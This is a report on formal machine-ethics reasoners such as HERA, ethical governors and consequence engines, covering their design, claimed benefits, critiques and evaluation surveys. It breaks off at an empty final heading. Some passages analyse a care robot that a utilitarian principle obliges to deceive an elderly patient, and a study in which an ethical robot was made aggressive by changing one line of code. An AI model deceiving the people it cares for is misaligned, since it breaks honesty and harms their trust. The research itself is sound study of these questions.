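# Do formal machine-ethics reasoning systems improve AI applications? The evidence from robots, healthcare and computational creativity

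## What is an ethical reasoner, and how does it reach a verdict?

Machine ethics is a research field spanning computer science and moral philosophy that aims to build ethical considerations into the decisions machines make. Researchers in the field typically write programs that take a description of a situation, apply a stated moral principle, and output the actions that the principle allows. They have written such programs for care robots, military robots, uncrewed aircraft and smart homes. They hope the programs will make people more willing to accept robots, improve healthcare decisions, and even produce inventive answers to moral problems. Whether those hopes are reasonable depends a good deal on what the programs compute.

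Machine ethics concerns the choices machines make, not the conduct of engineers or customers. *Machine Ethics*, by Anderson and Anderson, separates ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use them. Rules for users treat the machine as a tool and leave people responsible for using it well. The Andersons describe a demonstration video in which a reminder robot asks a woman whether she has taken her medication, asks to see the empty pillbox, and lectures her on the importance of her pills, while a relative watches over the internet. A care provider could set a policy on whether the relative may watch. But whether to lecture a competent adult comes up each time the robot selects its next action, and machine ethics tries to address decisions of this kind.

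The philosopher James Moor calls a machine an explicit ethical agent if it represents an ethical principle and calculates with it, much as a chess program represents the board and the legal moves. Many machines behave well without such reasoning. Moor calls a cash machine an implicit ethical agent, because its programmers made it pay out the right sum but nothing inside it represents honesty. His other two categories are machines that merely have ethical effects, such as the robot jockeys that replaced boys in Qatar's camel races, and full ethical agents, meaning humans. According to Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, the field mainly tries to build explicit agents. Susan Leigh Anderson argues for them because she thinks people will accept a machine as ethical only if it can justify its behaviour by a principle they find reasonable, in language they understand.

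An ethical reasoner is the software component of such a machine that applies explicit ethical rules or principles to a represented situation and returns a verdict on actions. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues define it as a function in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*. The function takes a situation, a set of possible actions and an "ethical encoding", which may consist of rules, obligations or numerical values, and returns the set of actions that it recommends or allows. In this report, an action is "permissible" if the principle in use allows it, so the same action may be permissible under one principle and forbidden under another. A reasoner is "deployed" if people outside the research team use it routinely, which excludes simulations, laboratory studies and pilots.

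### Four ways to build one

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. They use an older division of the field into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs. In a top-down design, programmers write an ethical theory into the machine. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from data. Hybrids combine the two. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, give the example of a system that learns how good or bad outcomes are and then applies a fixed theory to those values. Four designs recur often enough to need an introduction.

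The most literal top-down approach turns a moral principle into a logical formula. A person describes the situation in the same logical language, and the program checks whether the formula is true of the description. HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library from researchers in Freiburg and Denmark, works this way and includes several principles, so a user can check one situation against all of them. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes this flexibility as HERA's advantage over other attempts.

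An ethical governor sits between a robot's planning software and its motors, and it can block or replace what the planner proposes. Ronald Arkin designed the original for armed robots. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) describes it as suppressing, restricting or transforming lethal output to keep it within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Dennis and Fisher describe a governor for a robot that shares a space with a person who may walk into danger. The planner suggests points where the robot could intercept the person, and the governor ranks them by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting humans from harm first, obeying orders second and the robot's own survival third. Other governors enforce SLEEC rules, which state social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norms in the form "if this, then do that, unless..." *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor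 for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robot arms that combines a continuous risk estimate with a symbolic check of the rules. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents a related architecture based on reasons.

A third family learns its principle from cases that ethicists have already judged. It starts from W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which are obligations that hold unless a stronger one overrides them. Ross never said how to decide which duty is stronger when two conflict, so Susan Leigh Anderson proposed learning a decision principle by generalising from intuitions about particular cases. The procedure, which *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* in Philosophy Now traces partly to John Rawls, is to generalise from some cases, test the generalisation on others, and repeat until the principle agrees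 with intuition. The resulting principle is explicit, so people can read it and the machine can cite it, and the program still counts as an ethical reasoner. A neural network trained on the same cases would be harder to classify. A general-purpose language model falls outside the definition because it produces moral judgments without consulting any fixed principle.

Alan Winfield's consequence engine instead predicts an action's consequences by simulation. The robot carries an internal model of its surroundings and of itself, including its own controller. It runs each candidate action through the model, and safety or ethical logic then filters the actions by their predicted outcomes. The simulator can predict that stepping in front of a person will turn them away from a hole, so nobody has to write that down in advance, but people still have to write the logic that ranks the outcomes. The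 designs overlap in practice, and Dennis and Fisher's governor takes its predictions from such a simulator. Nobody seems to have merged them fully, and *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners* (2025) says that joining sophisticated ethical theories to adaptive learning in a single architecture is an open challenge.

### How HERA describes a situation

HERA is worth examining closely because its definitions are short enough to work through by hand. They come from *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel. The three also built Immanuel, a conversational robot head that runs the software, and have used it in studies with human participants.

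HERA's input is a causal agency model, a formal description of a situation in six parts, written (A, C, F, I, u, W). In the runaway trolley case, for example, a trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a sidetrack, where it will kill one.

- **A** is the set of actions: throw the switch, or refrain.
- **C** is the set of consequences that may or may not come about: the one dies, the five die.
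- **F** holds the causal links, one equation for each consequence. "One dies := throw" means that the one dies exactly when the bystander throws the switch. "Five die := not throw" covers the others.
- **I** lists what the agent intends by each action. By throwing the switch, the bystander intends to throw it and intends that the five should not die.
- **u** gives each action and consequence a whole number for how good or bad it is. Lindner and colleagues use −1 for the death of the one and −5 for the death of the five, with +1 and +5 for their survival.
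- **W** is the set of options open to the agent. Each option makes exactly one action true.

Every action and consequence is either true or false, with no probabilities or degrees, and the causal links cannot form a loop. Once somebody picks an option, the program can therefore work out all the consequences in order, starting with those that depend only on the action, then the consequences of those, and so on.

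Some principles also depend on what caused what. HERA uses a but-for test adapted from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's theory of causation. An event x is a but-for cause of an event y (written x ⇝ y) if both happen and y would not have happened without x. To test this, the program sets x to false, works through the equations again and checks whether y is still true.

Refraining has its own action variable in HERA, but that variable never appears in an equation, so refraining never causes anything. If the bystander does nothing, the five die, but in the model doing nothing did not cause their deaths. Lindner and Möllney, in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, explain that this is how the models express the difference between causing harm and letting it happen. Many moral philosophers want that distinction, but HERA's designers adopted it as a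 modelling convention, and the program does not derive it.

The but-for test also has an awkward consequence, which another of Lindner and colleagues' examples illustrates. An overloaded boat is sinking. If the crew throws the biggest person overboard, he dies and the other three passengers live. Otherwise, all four drown. Because he still dies when "throw" is set to false, by the but-for test throwing him into the sea did not cause his death. The principle of double effect, which many people know as the principle that forbids using a person as a means, therefore permits the crew to drown him. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that this looks like a contradiction and trace it to the definition of causation. They set aside Halpern's more elaborate definitions as irrelevant to the paper.

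### Three principles

An ethical principle is a formula, and the reasoner judges an action by checking whether the formula is true in the model. Lindner and colleagues define three such principles.

The **utilitarian principle** ignores causes and intentions and adds up the values of everything that is true under an option, including the value of bad things not happening. It permits an option if no alternative has a higher total (u(option) ≥ u(every alternative)). Throwing the switch scores −1 + 5 = 4 and refraining scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the bystander must throw the switch.

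The **Pareto principle** permits any option that no other option dominates, without adding up consequences. Option a dominates option b when every good consequence of b is also a consequence of a, every bad consequence of a is also a consequence of b, and a is better than b in at least one respect. In the trolley case, the principle permits both options because each kills someone who would survive under the other, so neither dominates. In the boat case, throwing the man overboard dominates because he dies either way and throwing him saves the other three.

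The **principle of double effect** is the one that brings in causes and intentions. It has its roots in Catholic theology, and its core idea is that an agent may accept harm as an unintended and proportionate side effect but may not use harm as a means. HERA permits an action under this principle if it meets five conditions:

1. *Act.* The action itself is good or neutral: u(action) ≥ 0.
2. *No bad intention.* Nothing that the agent intends is bad: u(c) ≥ 0 for every intended c.
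3. *Good intention.* The agent intends at least one good thing: u(c) > 0 for some intended c.
4. *Means.* Nothing bad is a cause of something good. There is no pair with x ⇝ y, u(x) < 0 and u(y) > 0.
5. *Proportion.* The values of the consequences that the action causes add up to more than zero.

Throwing the trolley switch passes. Diverting the trolley saves the five, and the death of the one is a side effect that does not help to save them.

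The library also contains a do-no-harm principle, which forbids any action that causes something bad. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) sets out a later addition, a version of Kant's rule against treating people merely as means. A teaching example in the University of Edinburgh's *Machine Ethics Hands-On Session* illustrates how strict this rule is. Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will please Celia, and Alice's happiness is not part of his goal. Alice is then a means and not an end, so the formula is false and Bob may not give her the flowers, even though they delight her.

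Along with the verdict, HERA lists which conditions an action meets and which it violates. Immanuel uses this list to choose from prepared sentences, so it can tell a listener that lying is wrong because it would use a bad means. The explanation has the merit of accurately reflecting the calculation.

### The lying dilemma

Lindner and colleagues' third example is closer to the work a robot might really do. A care robot has to get Mr Smith, who is elderly and very unmotivated, to exercise and eat well. The question is whether the robot may lie to him by saying that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. Mr Smith would believe the lie and do his exercises.

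The model has two actions, lying and refraining, and a single causal chain:

lie → false belief → motivation → exercise → health

Each arrow stands for an equation. For instance, "health := exercise" means that Mr Smith is healthy exactly when he exercises. The false belief is worth −1, health +5 and ill health −5. Motivation and exercise have no value of their own. In lying, the robot intends only the lie itself and Mr Smith's health.

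Under the utilitarian principle, lying scores −1 + 5 = 4. Refraining scores −5 because Mr Smith stays unwell, plus the value of the absence of a false belief, which the paper does not give for this case. If that value is 0, the total is −5. If it is +1, by analogy with the trolley case, the total is −4. Lying scores higher either way, so the principle permits lying and forbids refraining, and a utilitarian robot is obliged to deceive Mr Smith.

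The principle of double effect forbids the lie because it fails the means condition. It meets the other conditions, since the act is neutral in itself, health is a good thing to intend, the robot does not intend the false belief, and the total of 4 is above zero. But without the false belief there would be no motivation, no exercise and no health. The false belief therefore causes health (false belief ⇝ health), and the means condition rules out achieving a good effect through a bad one. Lindner and colleagues are not quite consistent about refraining. Their summary of verdicts marks it "not applicable", since refraining causes nothing for the principle to assess, while their text calls it permissible.

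The Pareto principle permits both lying and refraining, because neither option dominates the other. Lying is better for Mr Smith's health but worse for the truth of his beliefs.

The same description has now produced three different answers. Lindner and colleagues consider this disagreement useful, because a robot whose principles conflict could signal uncertainty, hesitate, or ask a person. This is reasonable, but it leaves the robot without a decision. Somebody still has to choose one principle or a rule for combining several, because HERA does not make that choice.

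### How far the verdict depends on the numbers

Lindner and colleagues' paper assigns −1 to a false belief and +5 to health without deriving these values, which are there to illustrate the method. The table below shows the effect of changing the false belief's value while keeping health at +5 and ill health at −5. The results are this report's own calculations from HERA's definitions and do not appear in the paper. Because the paper leaves open the value of *not* having a false belief, the table gives the utilitarian verdict twice, once with that value at 0 and once with it equal and opposite to the false belief's value (so −6 pairs with +6).

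| Value of false belief | Utilitarian, absence worth 0 | Utilitarian, absence mirrored | Double effect on the lie | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | only lying | only lying | permits | only lying |
| −1 (as in the paper) | only lying | only lying | forbids | both options |
| −5 | only lying | both options | forbids | both options |
| −6 | only lying | only refraining | forbids | both options |
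| −10 | both options | only refraining | forbids | both options |
| −11 | only refraining | only refraining | forbids | both options |

If the absence of a false belief is worth 0, the utilitarian verdict turns against lying once the false belief is rated below −10. At −10 both options score −5, and at −11 lying scores −6 and loses. If the absence instead has the equal and opposite value to the false belief, the verdict changes below −5. A modeller who leaves the default in place without considering the value of an accurate belief could therefore halve or double the threshold at which the robot stops lying.

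Double effect is less sensitive to the assigned values, but its verdict still depends on them. The means condition considers only the sign of the harm's value, so any negative value, however small, rules out the lie. If the value rises from −1 to 0, the robot may lie. The Pareto principle's verdict also changes at 0, where lying dominates and the principle forbids honesty instead of permitting both options.

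Dennis and Fisher found by accident that a small negative value can make a double-effect reasoner forbid a plan with a much larger benefit. They were working on Juno, a reimplementation of HERA, and had built a double-effect model of a smart home that controls the lights and can try to evacuate the residents. In their scenario, the house is on fire and it is dark, so people can see to leave only if the lights are on. They gave "people are safe" a value of +10 and "lights on" a value of −1, for the electricity. The means condition forbade the evacuation plan because "lights on" was slightly bad and was a cause of the residents' safety. A utilitarian sum over the same two numbers gives +9 for lighting the house and evacuating it, and 0 for doing nothing.

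The people who made this mistake were experts in these systems, and every line of the model looked sensible. Dennis and Fisher use the example to argue that a reasoner can be wrong even after its stakeholders have read and approved the model. Juno's designers could not at first agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate, later consequence of the lights being on, so that this bad effect is no longer a step on the way to safety.

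That repair works, but it also lets a modeller get either verdict from the same principle and the same total by choosing where in the causal chain to put the negative value. In the case of Mr Smith (this too is the present author's own calculation), the modeller can give the false belief itself a value of 0 and add a further consequence, "Mr Smith has been wronged", which follows from the false belief and is worth −1. The situation has not changed and the total is still 4, but the wrong is now a side effect that causes none of the good, so double effect permits the lie.

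Lindner and Möllney similarly conclude from the trolley problem that a moral judgment depends on how someone conceives of the situation as well as on the principle. HERA's deontological principle, which judges acts by their own character and not by their results, permits pulling the lever if the modeller has marked the pull as neutral and forbids it if the modeller has marked it as bad. Textbooks often say that deontology forbids pulling the lever.

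### What people must supply

Someone must write the causal agency model before HERA can be used. Lindner and colleagues list this among the limitations of their work. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* goes further and says that an autonomous agent relying on HERA cannot revise its causal graph when it meets new information or a new environment.

The model first lists the **options**. Mr Smith's robot can lie or do nothing. It cannot offer to exercise with him or ring his daughter, because nobody put those actions in the model and the reasoner cannot add new ones. The model then specifies the **causal links**, which make the lie certain to work. To represent a Mr Smith who doesn't believe the lie, or who exercises for a week and stops, the model would need different equations.

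The **intentions** are hard to specify. In the lying model, the robot intends Mr Smith's health but not his false belief. Another modeller could reasonably add the false belief, since the lie would achieve nothing unless he believed it, and then the lie would fail the condition on bad intentions as well. When Dennis and colleagues embedded HERA in Juno, they found that users struggled to specify the goal of each action, because this requires a strong understanding of the whole causal network. They had the software infer those goals from a simpler list of goals for the system.

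Finally, the **values** change with the situation. In one smart-home example from Dennis and colleagues, poor visibility is worth −10 during the day and evening and 0 at night, when people are asleep. To handle this, Dennis and colleagues attach a context to each set of values and let the program switch between sets, so people must write several sets and say when each applies.

Lindner and colleagues sketch a way for the robot to learn the values instead. The robot holds several candidate models, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities as it watches people praise or condemn things. In their toy example, it does not know whether baking a cake or killing three people is good or bad, so it starts with four models, each with a probability of 0.25. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death, the probability of the model in which cake is good and death is bad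 rises to 0.64. The robot's confidence that baking is permissible under the utilitarian principle rises from 0.5 to 0.8. This standard Bayesian updating leaves the modeller less to specify, but it covers only values, and Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work. People also wrote the four candidate models and set the probability that the robot sees praise for something good at 0.8.

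## What benefits do developers claim?

Ethical reasoners need the causal links, intentions and values written down for every situation. This is a lot of work, and developers have given several reasons for thinking it worthwhile. Some of their claims are about the software, for instance that it follows its own rules, and a programmer can check those without involving users. Other claims are about people, for instance that patients will fare better or that the public will trust the machine. A reasoner could follow its rules perfectly without helping patients.

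### HERA's reasons for using several principles

Lindner and colleagues observed in 2017 that most attempts at moral robots either labelled particular actions as forbidden or maximised a utilitarian score. They gave three reasons for wanting a robot programmed with several moral views.

One claimed benefit is that an action that several principles accept might be acceptable to more people. This sounds plausible, but HERA's principles are not independent of each other. If one option Pareto-dominates another, it also has the higher total value, so the utilitarian principle forbids the dominated option. The Pareto principle therefore permits everything that the utilitarian principle permits, and its verdict adds no information when both accept an action.

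In HERA's examples, all three principles permit both throwing the trolley switch and throwing the biggest person off the sinking boat. If agreement among principles is a guide to acceptability, people should be about as comfortable with drowning the passenger as with diverting the trolley. That would be surprising, but a survey could test it.

Their second reason, which the lying dilemma illustrated, is that a robot whose principles disagree can signal its uncertainty and ask people. Lindner and colleagues cite an experiment that two of them ran with others, in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles disagreed in exactly the cases that participants rated as morally difficult. The definitions help explain this, because the two principles can disagree only when the option with the best total is worse in some respect than an alternative, as in the trolley case.

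However, principles can also disagree over trivial trade-offs. In the burning smart home, the utilitarian principle requires evacuation, while the Pareto principle also permits doing nothing, because doing nothing saves electricity. If the system paused whenever principles disagreed, it would stop to consult the residents during a fire. To be useful, the signal must appear in hard cases but not in easy ones.

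The remaining reason is that different moral views can give robots different personalities. This would be true if users could tell apart two robots that differed only in their principles. The benefit is less clear. A woman choosing a care robot for her father presumably wants to know whether it will lie to him, and learning that this depends on the robot's personality would not reassure her much.

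### Explanation, proof and trust

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects the views of eight researchers and commentators, who mostly wrote separately and often disagreed. In it, Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson argue that public trust depends on both consistency and a machine's ability to cite its principle. They add that anyone who doubts the principle can examine the cases that led to each of its clauses.

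This claim is partly about the software, whose explanations either match its calculations or don't, and partly about the people who hear them. Winfield, in the same article, says that an elderly woman should be able to ask her robot why it did something, or what it would do if she fell. The answers would help her predict its behaviour, and she might come to trust it if it then did as she expected. But he doubts that her trust would have much to do with whether the behaviour was ethical. If he is right, a robot with no moral principles that described its plans clearly would earn as much trust. A study of the Andersons' claim therefore needs such a robot for comparison, because any explanation would look good compared with none.

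Trust also needs to be defined more carefully than it usually is. In *Ethics and Trust*, a report on a 2019 research seminar, Fisher, List and colleagues say that concerns about ethics and trust hold back autonomous systems more than engineering problems do. At that seminar, the psychologist Bertram Malle distinguished trust that a robot is capable and reliable from moral trust, which is trust that it is sincere and ethical. An ethical reasoner ought to raise moral trust in particular, but a questionnaire that only asks people whether they trust the robot could not show which kind of trust had changed.

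Developers also say they can prove properties of explicit rules. *Machine Ethics: The Design and Governance of Ethical AI and Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Michael and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot by Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues that guards a prisoner of war and must decide whether to answer an attack with violence. Its rules about which actions are forbidden, permitted or obligatory are written in a logic that allows formal verification. One common method is model checking, which automatically searches every state of a formal model to see whether a stated property always holds.

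This claim is the clearest of them but also the narrowest. Model checking could confirm that the smart home applies the doctrine of double effect correctly in every state, and the home would still not evacuate its residents. A proof doesn't show whether people specified the right model or property.

### Norms, care and better judgment

Wallach and Allen wrote in *Moral Machines* (2009) that people who rely on a machine working away from its owners need confidence that it will follow appropriate norms. Scheutz goes further in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* (2016), claiming that, short of banning autonomous robots, the only way to minimise the harm they do is to build ones that can detect and resolve morally charged situations as humans would.

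He argues for this by considering simpler fixes. Suppose one of a robot's rules would make it do something wrong in a certain situation. Its programmer can add a list of forbidden actions, but then the robot may do nothing, which can also be wrong. The programmer could forbid inaction too and have the robot choose the best remaining action, but sometimes there is none. The robot could then choose whichever action has the highest utility, but its utility function may not account for how serious each wrong is. If the programmer adds penalties for moral wrongs, somebody has to decide how to combine them with penalties for things like energy use, since a robot should not leave a badly wounded person behind because carrying them uses too much energy.

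In Scheutz's hardest case, a patient wakes in excruciating pain and asks a care robot for medication. The robot must consult a remote supervisor before giving any, but the wireless connection is down. It knows that the drug would be harmless. Scheutz thinks a human carer would weigh duties, norms and empathy here, and that the robot needs something similar. The case is also difficult for HERA's proposal that an uncertain robot should ask somebody, because the robot can't reach its supervisor.

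The argument shows convincingly that patches eventually stop being enough, but not that an explicit reasoner avoids the same difficulty, because somebody still has to specify how much pain outweighs how much disobedience. "The only way to minimise human harm" is also a claim about rates of harm, so supporting it would require counting injuries and broken rules among robots with a reasoner and similar robots with ordinary safety measures.

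In healthcare, developers usually start from the shortage of carers. In his contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, Adam Poulsen wants care robots to adapt to each patient's values within limits already set by safe design. His example is a wheelchair that lets an impatient user take over the steering and speed, but locks the controls if a collision is near. He reports a study with 102 participants in which a robot of this kind proved acceptable and usable. He also suggests that respecting patients' values might reduce psychological harm and, ultimately, physical harm. This suggestion is a conjecture, and a patient's approval of a robot is weak evidence that the robot reduces harm.

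The boldest claim is that machines could make better moral judgements than people. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018), which rejects this claim, quotes the computer scientist James Gips, who suggested in 1994 that a robot could live the flawless moral life that few humans manage. It also cites Ronald Arkin's argument that military robots would not rape or pillage. The Andersons argue that evolution has biased people towards themselves and their own group, but that designers can leave this bias out of robots, and well-behaved robots could then serve as role models. Winfield disagrees with his co-authors and says that existing prototypes are in no sense better than humans at moral reasoning.

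The Andersons train machines on ethicists' judgments and count agreement with ethicists as success. Such a machine might agree with ethicists more often than an ordinary nurse or soldier does, but this test can't show it outdoing the ethicists. Where there is no consensus, the Andersons would not let machines act autonomously.

*Making Moral Machines* (Formosa and Ryan, 2021) reports a related claim by the Andersons, who say that their program extracted from experts' judgments a principle of medical ethics that nobody had stated before. Of the developers' claims covered here, this is the closest to one about creativity.

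The table lists what would test each claim. Only the verification claim can be tested with software alone, and the others require human judges, users or patients, or a robot working among people.

| Claim | What to measure | Comparator | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among principles predicts acceptance | People's ratings of the actions | The verdict of one principle | Ratings don't rise with the number of principles |
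| Disagreement shows when to ask | Which cases make the robot ask, and how hard people find them | A robot with a fixed list of cases to ask about | It asks in easy cases or acts alone in hard ones |
| Principles create personalities | Whether users can tell the robots apart | Robots with one principle and different scripts | Users notice only the script |
| The robot can explain itself | Whether listeners predict its next action | A robot that states its plans without moral reasons | Predictions are no better |
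| People can verify the rules | Whether a property holds in every state of the model | Tests on a sample of cases | A counterexample |
| The robot keeps to agreed norms | Breaches and injuries in use | The same robot with fixed safety rules | Breaches are as common |
| Care improves | Patients' health, distress and freedom to refuse | The same robot without the reasoner, and ordinary care | Patients do no better |
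| Machines judge better than people | Blind ratings by ethicists who did not supply the training cases | People with the same information and time | People do as well |
| Programs find new principles | Whether specialists think the principle new and sound | Ethicists who study the same cases unaided | They already knew it, or find it too |

### Does anyone need such machines?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins agree that robots will work in hospitals and war zones. They deny that these robots therefore need moral reasoning, because a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Trainers make a therapy dog safe to work among vulnerable people without expecting it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, advises a human operator, who makes the decision.

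Some critics of moral machines treat harm as a safety problem. Lawnmowers have guards and lift doors have sensors, and nobody has proposed giving either the ability to reason morally. Advocates argue that robots are becoming too complex for designers to foresee what they will do. The critics reply that designers can restrict where a robot works. The designers of the Go program AlphaGo cannot predict its moves, but it endangers nobody because it only plays Go. The critics also find it inconsistent to promote moral machines both because robots are unpredictable and because people will trust them.

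Their remaining objections concern the content of morality. For example, a car's breathalyser might stop a woman who has been drinking from driving away from a violent partner, which could count as preventing misuse or as causing a disaster. They argue that nobody can call a machine a better moral reasoner without some standard of moral truth, that consistency is valuable only if the machine is consistently right, and that people who hand over moral decisions may lose the skill of making them. They also don't expect machines built on ethical theories to teach us much about human morality, because people's judgments depend heavily on emotion and circumstance. They conclude that developers now carry the burden of proof, and they call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics.

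Poulsen and colleagues concede that some arguments for moral machines are weak. Winfield agrees that such machines are not inevitable and is sceptical that they would increase trust. The philosopher Erica Neely calls the prevention of misuse "a pretty bad reason" for building them. But the contributors mostly resist the idea that safety is enough. Fabio Fossa imagines a robot that feeds a very weak but clear-minded patient who has decided to stop eating. The robot could safely go on feeding her, without causing injury, but many people would still think it was doing something terrible.

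Formosa and Ryan turn this objection into a general test. They agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but argue that a machine may need moral reasoning if it could allow harm by doing nothing, if it must weigh one person's safety against another's, or if safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medication. Even then, they say the machine needs moral reasoning only where handing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

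These examples refute the view that safe robots are always good enough, but they don't establish that a robot needs an ethical reasoner. Alejandro Rosas, another of Poulsen's co-authors, says that in a limited domain programmers can do the moral thinking beforehand and give the robot rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x". He thought that the healthcare robots of 2019 needed nothing more. A rule that tells the robot to stop and call a nurse when a competent patient refuses food would deal with Fossa's case without the robot having to represent autonomy. Formosa and Ryan's example of a simple moral machine is a car that, when it cannot avoid a crash, swerves towards the lane with fewer pedestrians because this maximises happiness. A car with a plain instruction to choose the emptier lane would do the same. Formosa and Ryan accept that the line between the two designs may sometimes be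 unclear.

The important empirical question is whether a reasoner handles unforeseen situations better than fixed rules do, and the two sides give opposite answers. The Andersons say they have observed ethical behaviour in unanticipated situations in their own projects, while van Wynsberghe and Robbins say robots appear to gain no critical or unique function from ethical reasoning. A fair trial would have equally careful teams of programmers build the two designs, then test both on cases neither team had seen.

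Several of the other disagreements are also empirical, but both sides mostly offer predictions. Winfield says nobody will know whether moral machines increase trust until there are field trials. Formosa and Ryan think trust could rise or fall, since a weapon that might hold its fire when it detects a child is harder to predict than a simple bomb, and a care robot that deceives a patient for her own good gives her a reason to trust it less. On whether people would lose moral skills, Poulsen recalls that Socrates expected writing to ruin people's memories, while Formosa and Ryan consider the danger real if people hand over much of their moral work to machines. Restricting where robots operate also has a measurable downside. Formosa and Ryan point out that if driverless cars could use only sealed-off zones, everyone elsewhere would depend on human drivers, who they think are more dangerous.

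Experiments cannot settle whether preventing harm deserves the word "moral", or whether people can trust a machine or merely rely on it. The dispute over better judgment is also partly conceptual. Formosa and Ryan argue that a driver in an emergency acts on instinct, whereas a car has time to take moral considerations into account, and that this can make the car's decision morally better without any assumption about moral truth. But they assume that explicit deliberation improves a decision, even though a car can deliberate quickly with bad values. That assumption is a large part of what their opponents doubt.

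In 2019 Winfield replied that a moratorium was premature because no explicit ethical agents were in real-world use and their commercial development had not begun. The burden-of-proof argument doesn't justify a ban either. If developers can't show a benefit, that is a good reason not to buy their robots, but a ban needs some evidence of danger. The best such evidence in this exchange comes from Winfield himself. He and Dieter Vanderelst made an ethical robot competitive or aggressive by changing less than one line of its code. The change was easy because the robot's ethical rules occupied only a few lines in one place, where anyone who wanted to corrupt them could find them.

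## How have ethical reasoners been evaluated?

Trials with patients or working robots are expensive, so developers of ethical reasoners have mostly used cheaper methods. Many have published no evaluation. The usual reference point is a 2020 survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, which classified ethical machines partly by how their developers had evaluated them.

The reviewers searched eight publication databases for the word "implementation" together with "machine ethics", "robot ethics" or a similar term. Of 706 results, 37 met their criteria. They then checked related work and the same authors' other papers until they found nothing new, which brought the total to 49. Each paper had to have ethical behaviour as its main subject and describe a system that was explicitly sensitive to ethical considerations, in enough detail for someone to build it. They excluded pure theory, theses and whole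 books. They sent a draft to 45 of the systems' developers, and the 18 replies led them to change six classifications.

Over half of the developers did not evaluate their systems, or did so only informally, such as by giving a few worked examples or stating that the results looked reasonable. About half of the others used tests, and the rest used formal proofs. Counting the entries in the survey's own classification table gives slightly different figures. The table has 50 entries because one paper describes two programs. Two systems appear in two rows below because their developers used two methods.

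| Evaluation | Systems |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| Worked examples, or results that looked reasonable | 14 |
| Test against experts' judgments | 6 |
| Test against lay people's judgments | 7 |
| Test against laws or other fixed rules | 4 |
| Proof or model checking | 10 |

By this count, exactly half had no evaluation or an informal one, and tests outnumbered proofs by 16 to 10. The difference hardly matters. A more important limitation is that the survey included only one paper per author when several described similar systems, so it can miss evidence published elsewhere. For example, it lists Lindner and colleagues' 2017 paper on HERA as having no evaluation, although HERA's developers have run studies with participants.

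Only about 27% of the systems processed their input automatically. For the rest, a person had to prepare the input in some way, so a test measured the program and that person's work together. Nearly 35% of the systems explained their output, so for about two thirds of them, nobody could test whether explanations increase trust.

### Worked examples and the missing right answer

In a worked example, the developers describe a situation, run the program and report its verdict. This shows that the program runs, and it lets readers follow the inference from principle to verdict. HERA's trolley, boat and lying cases are useful for this reason. But developers choose the cases, usually while building the system, so success on them is weak evidence that the system will handle new cases.

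Many of these examples are moral dilemmas. Vivek Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, also from 2020, calls simulated dilemmas the most popular means of evaluation and lists a common set, including the trolley problem, the lying dilemma and the Burning Room, in which a robot must decide whether to risk itself for an object without knowing how much the owner values it. Developers treat a system as successful if it resolves the dilemma in a particular way. Nallur accepts that the set may reflect the biases of the technologists who picked it, but he expects engineers to keep using dilemmas because they feel they need benchmarks and nobody has offered an objective alternative.

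Dilemmas are poor tests of an ethical reasoner because people disagree about the right answer, so there is no agreed standard to judge the program against. HERA gave three different answers about whether a robot may lie to Mr Smith, and running the example again cannot show which is right. Dennis and Fisher point out that this makes ethical reasoners difficult to verify. The obvious thing to prove is that the reasoner always does the right thing, but for some inputs nobody can say what that is. They conclude that verification has to aim at more than correct answers.

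In their survey, Tolmeijer and colleagues consider three substitutes for a known correct answer: what most people think, what ethicists think and what the law says. Majority opinion varies between cultures and has been badly wrong, as it was about slavery. Ethicists disagree on fundamental questions. The law doesn't cover most everyday conduct, and in most contexts it would allow a care robot to lie. But Tolmeijer and colleagues also warn against exaggerating the problem, since dilemmas like the runaway trolley are rare and people largely agree about ordinary situations.

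One could therefore test reasoners only on cases where people agree on the right answer. Zhong and colleagues describe a benchmark called ETHICS that does this, using everyday scenarios chosen so that the ethical choice is clear. But clear cases are also the easiest to cover with fixed rules, so a high score would not show that the reasoner was worth building. Such a test would be more useful as a minimum standard, since a system that fails clear cases should not be trusted with hard ones.

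Another response is for developers to elicit the values of the people affected, write them into the model and have those people approve it. One could then call the system correct by construction and skip further checks. Dennis and Fisher reject this because people can agree with every value in a model and still be appalled by what it does. Their smart home refused to evacuate during a fire, but they think many people would have approved its rules, even if they had read them in plain English.

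Sign-off also leaves open who should give it. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) proposes an agent that learns moral reasons from feedback, and lists among its unsolved problems who is entitled to act as the moral judge and by what procedure that should be decided. If the same judge both trained and assessed such an agent, the assessment would mainly measure how well it had learned one person's views.

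### What a proof can establish

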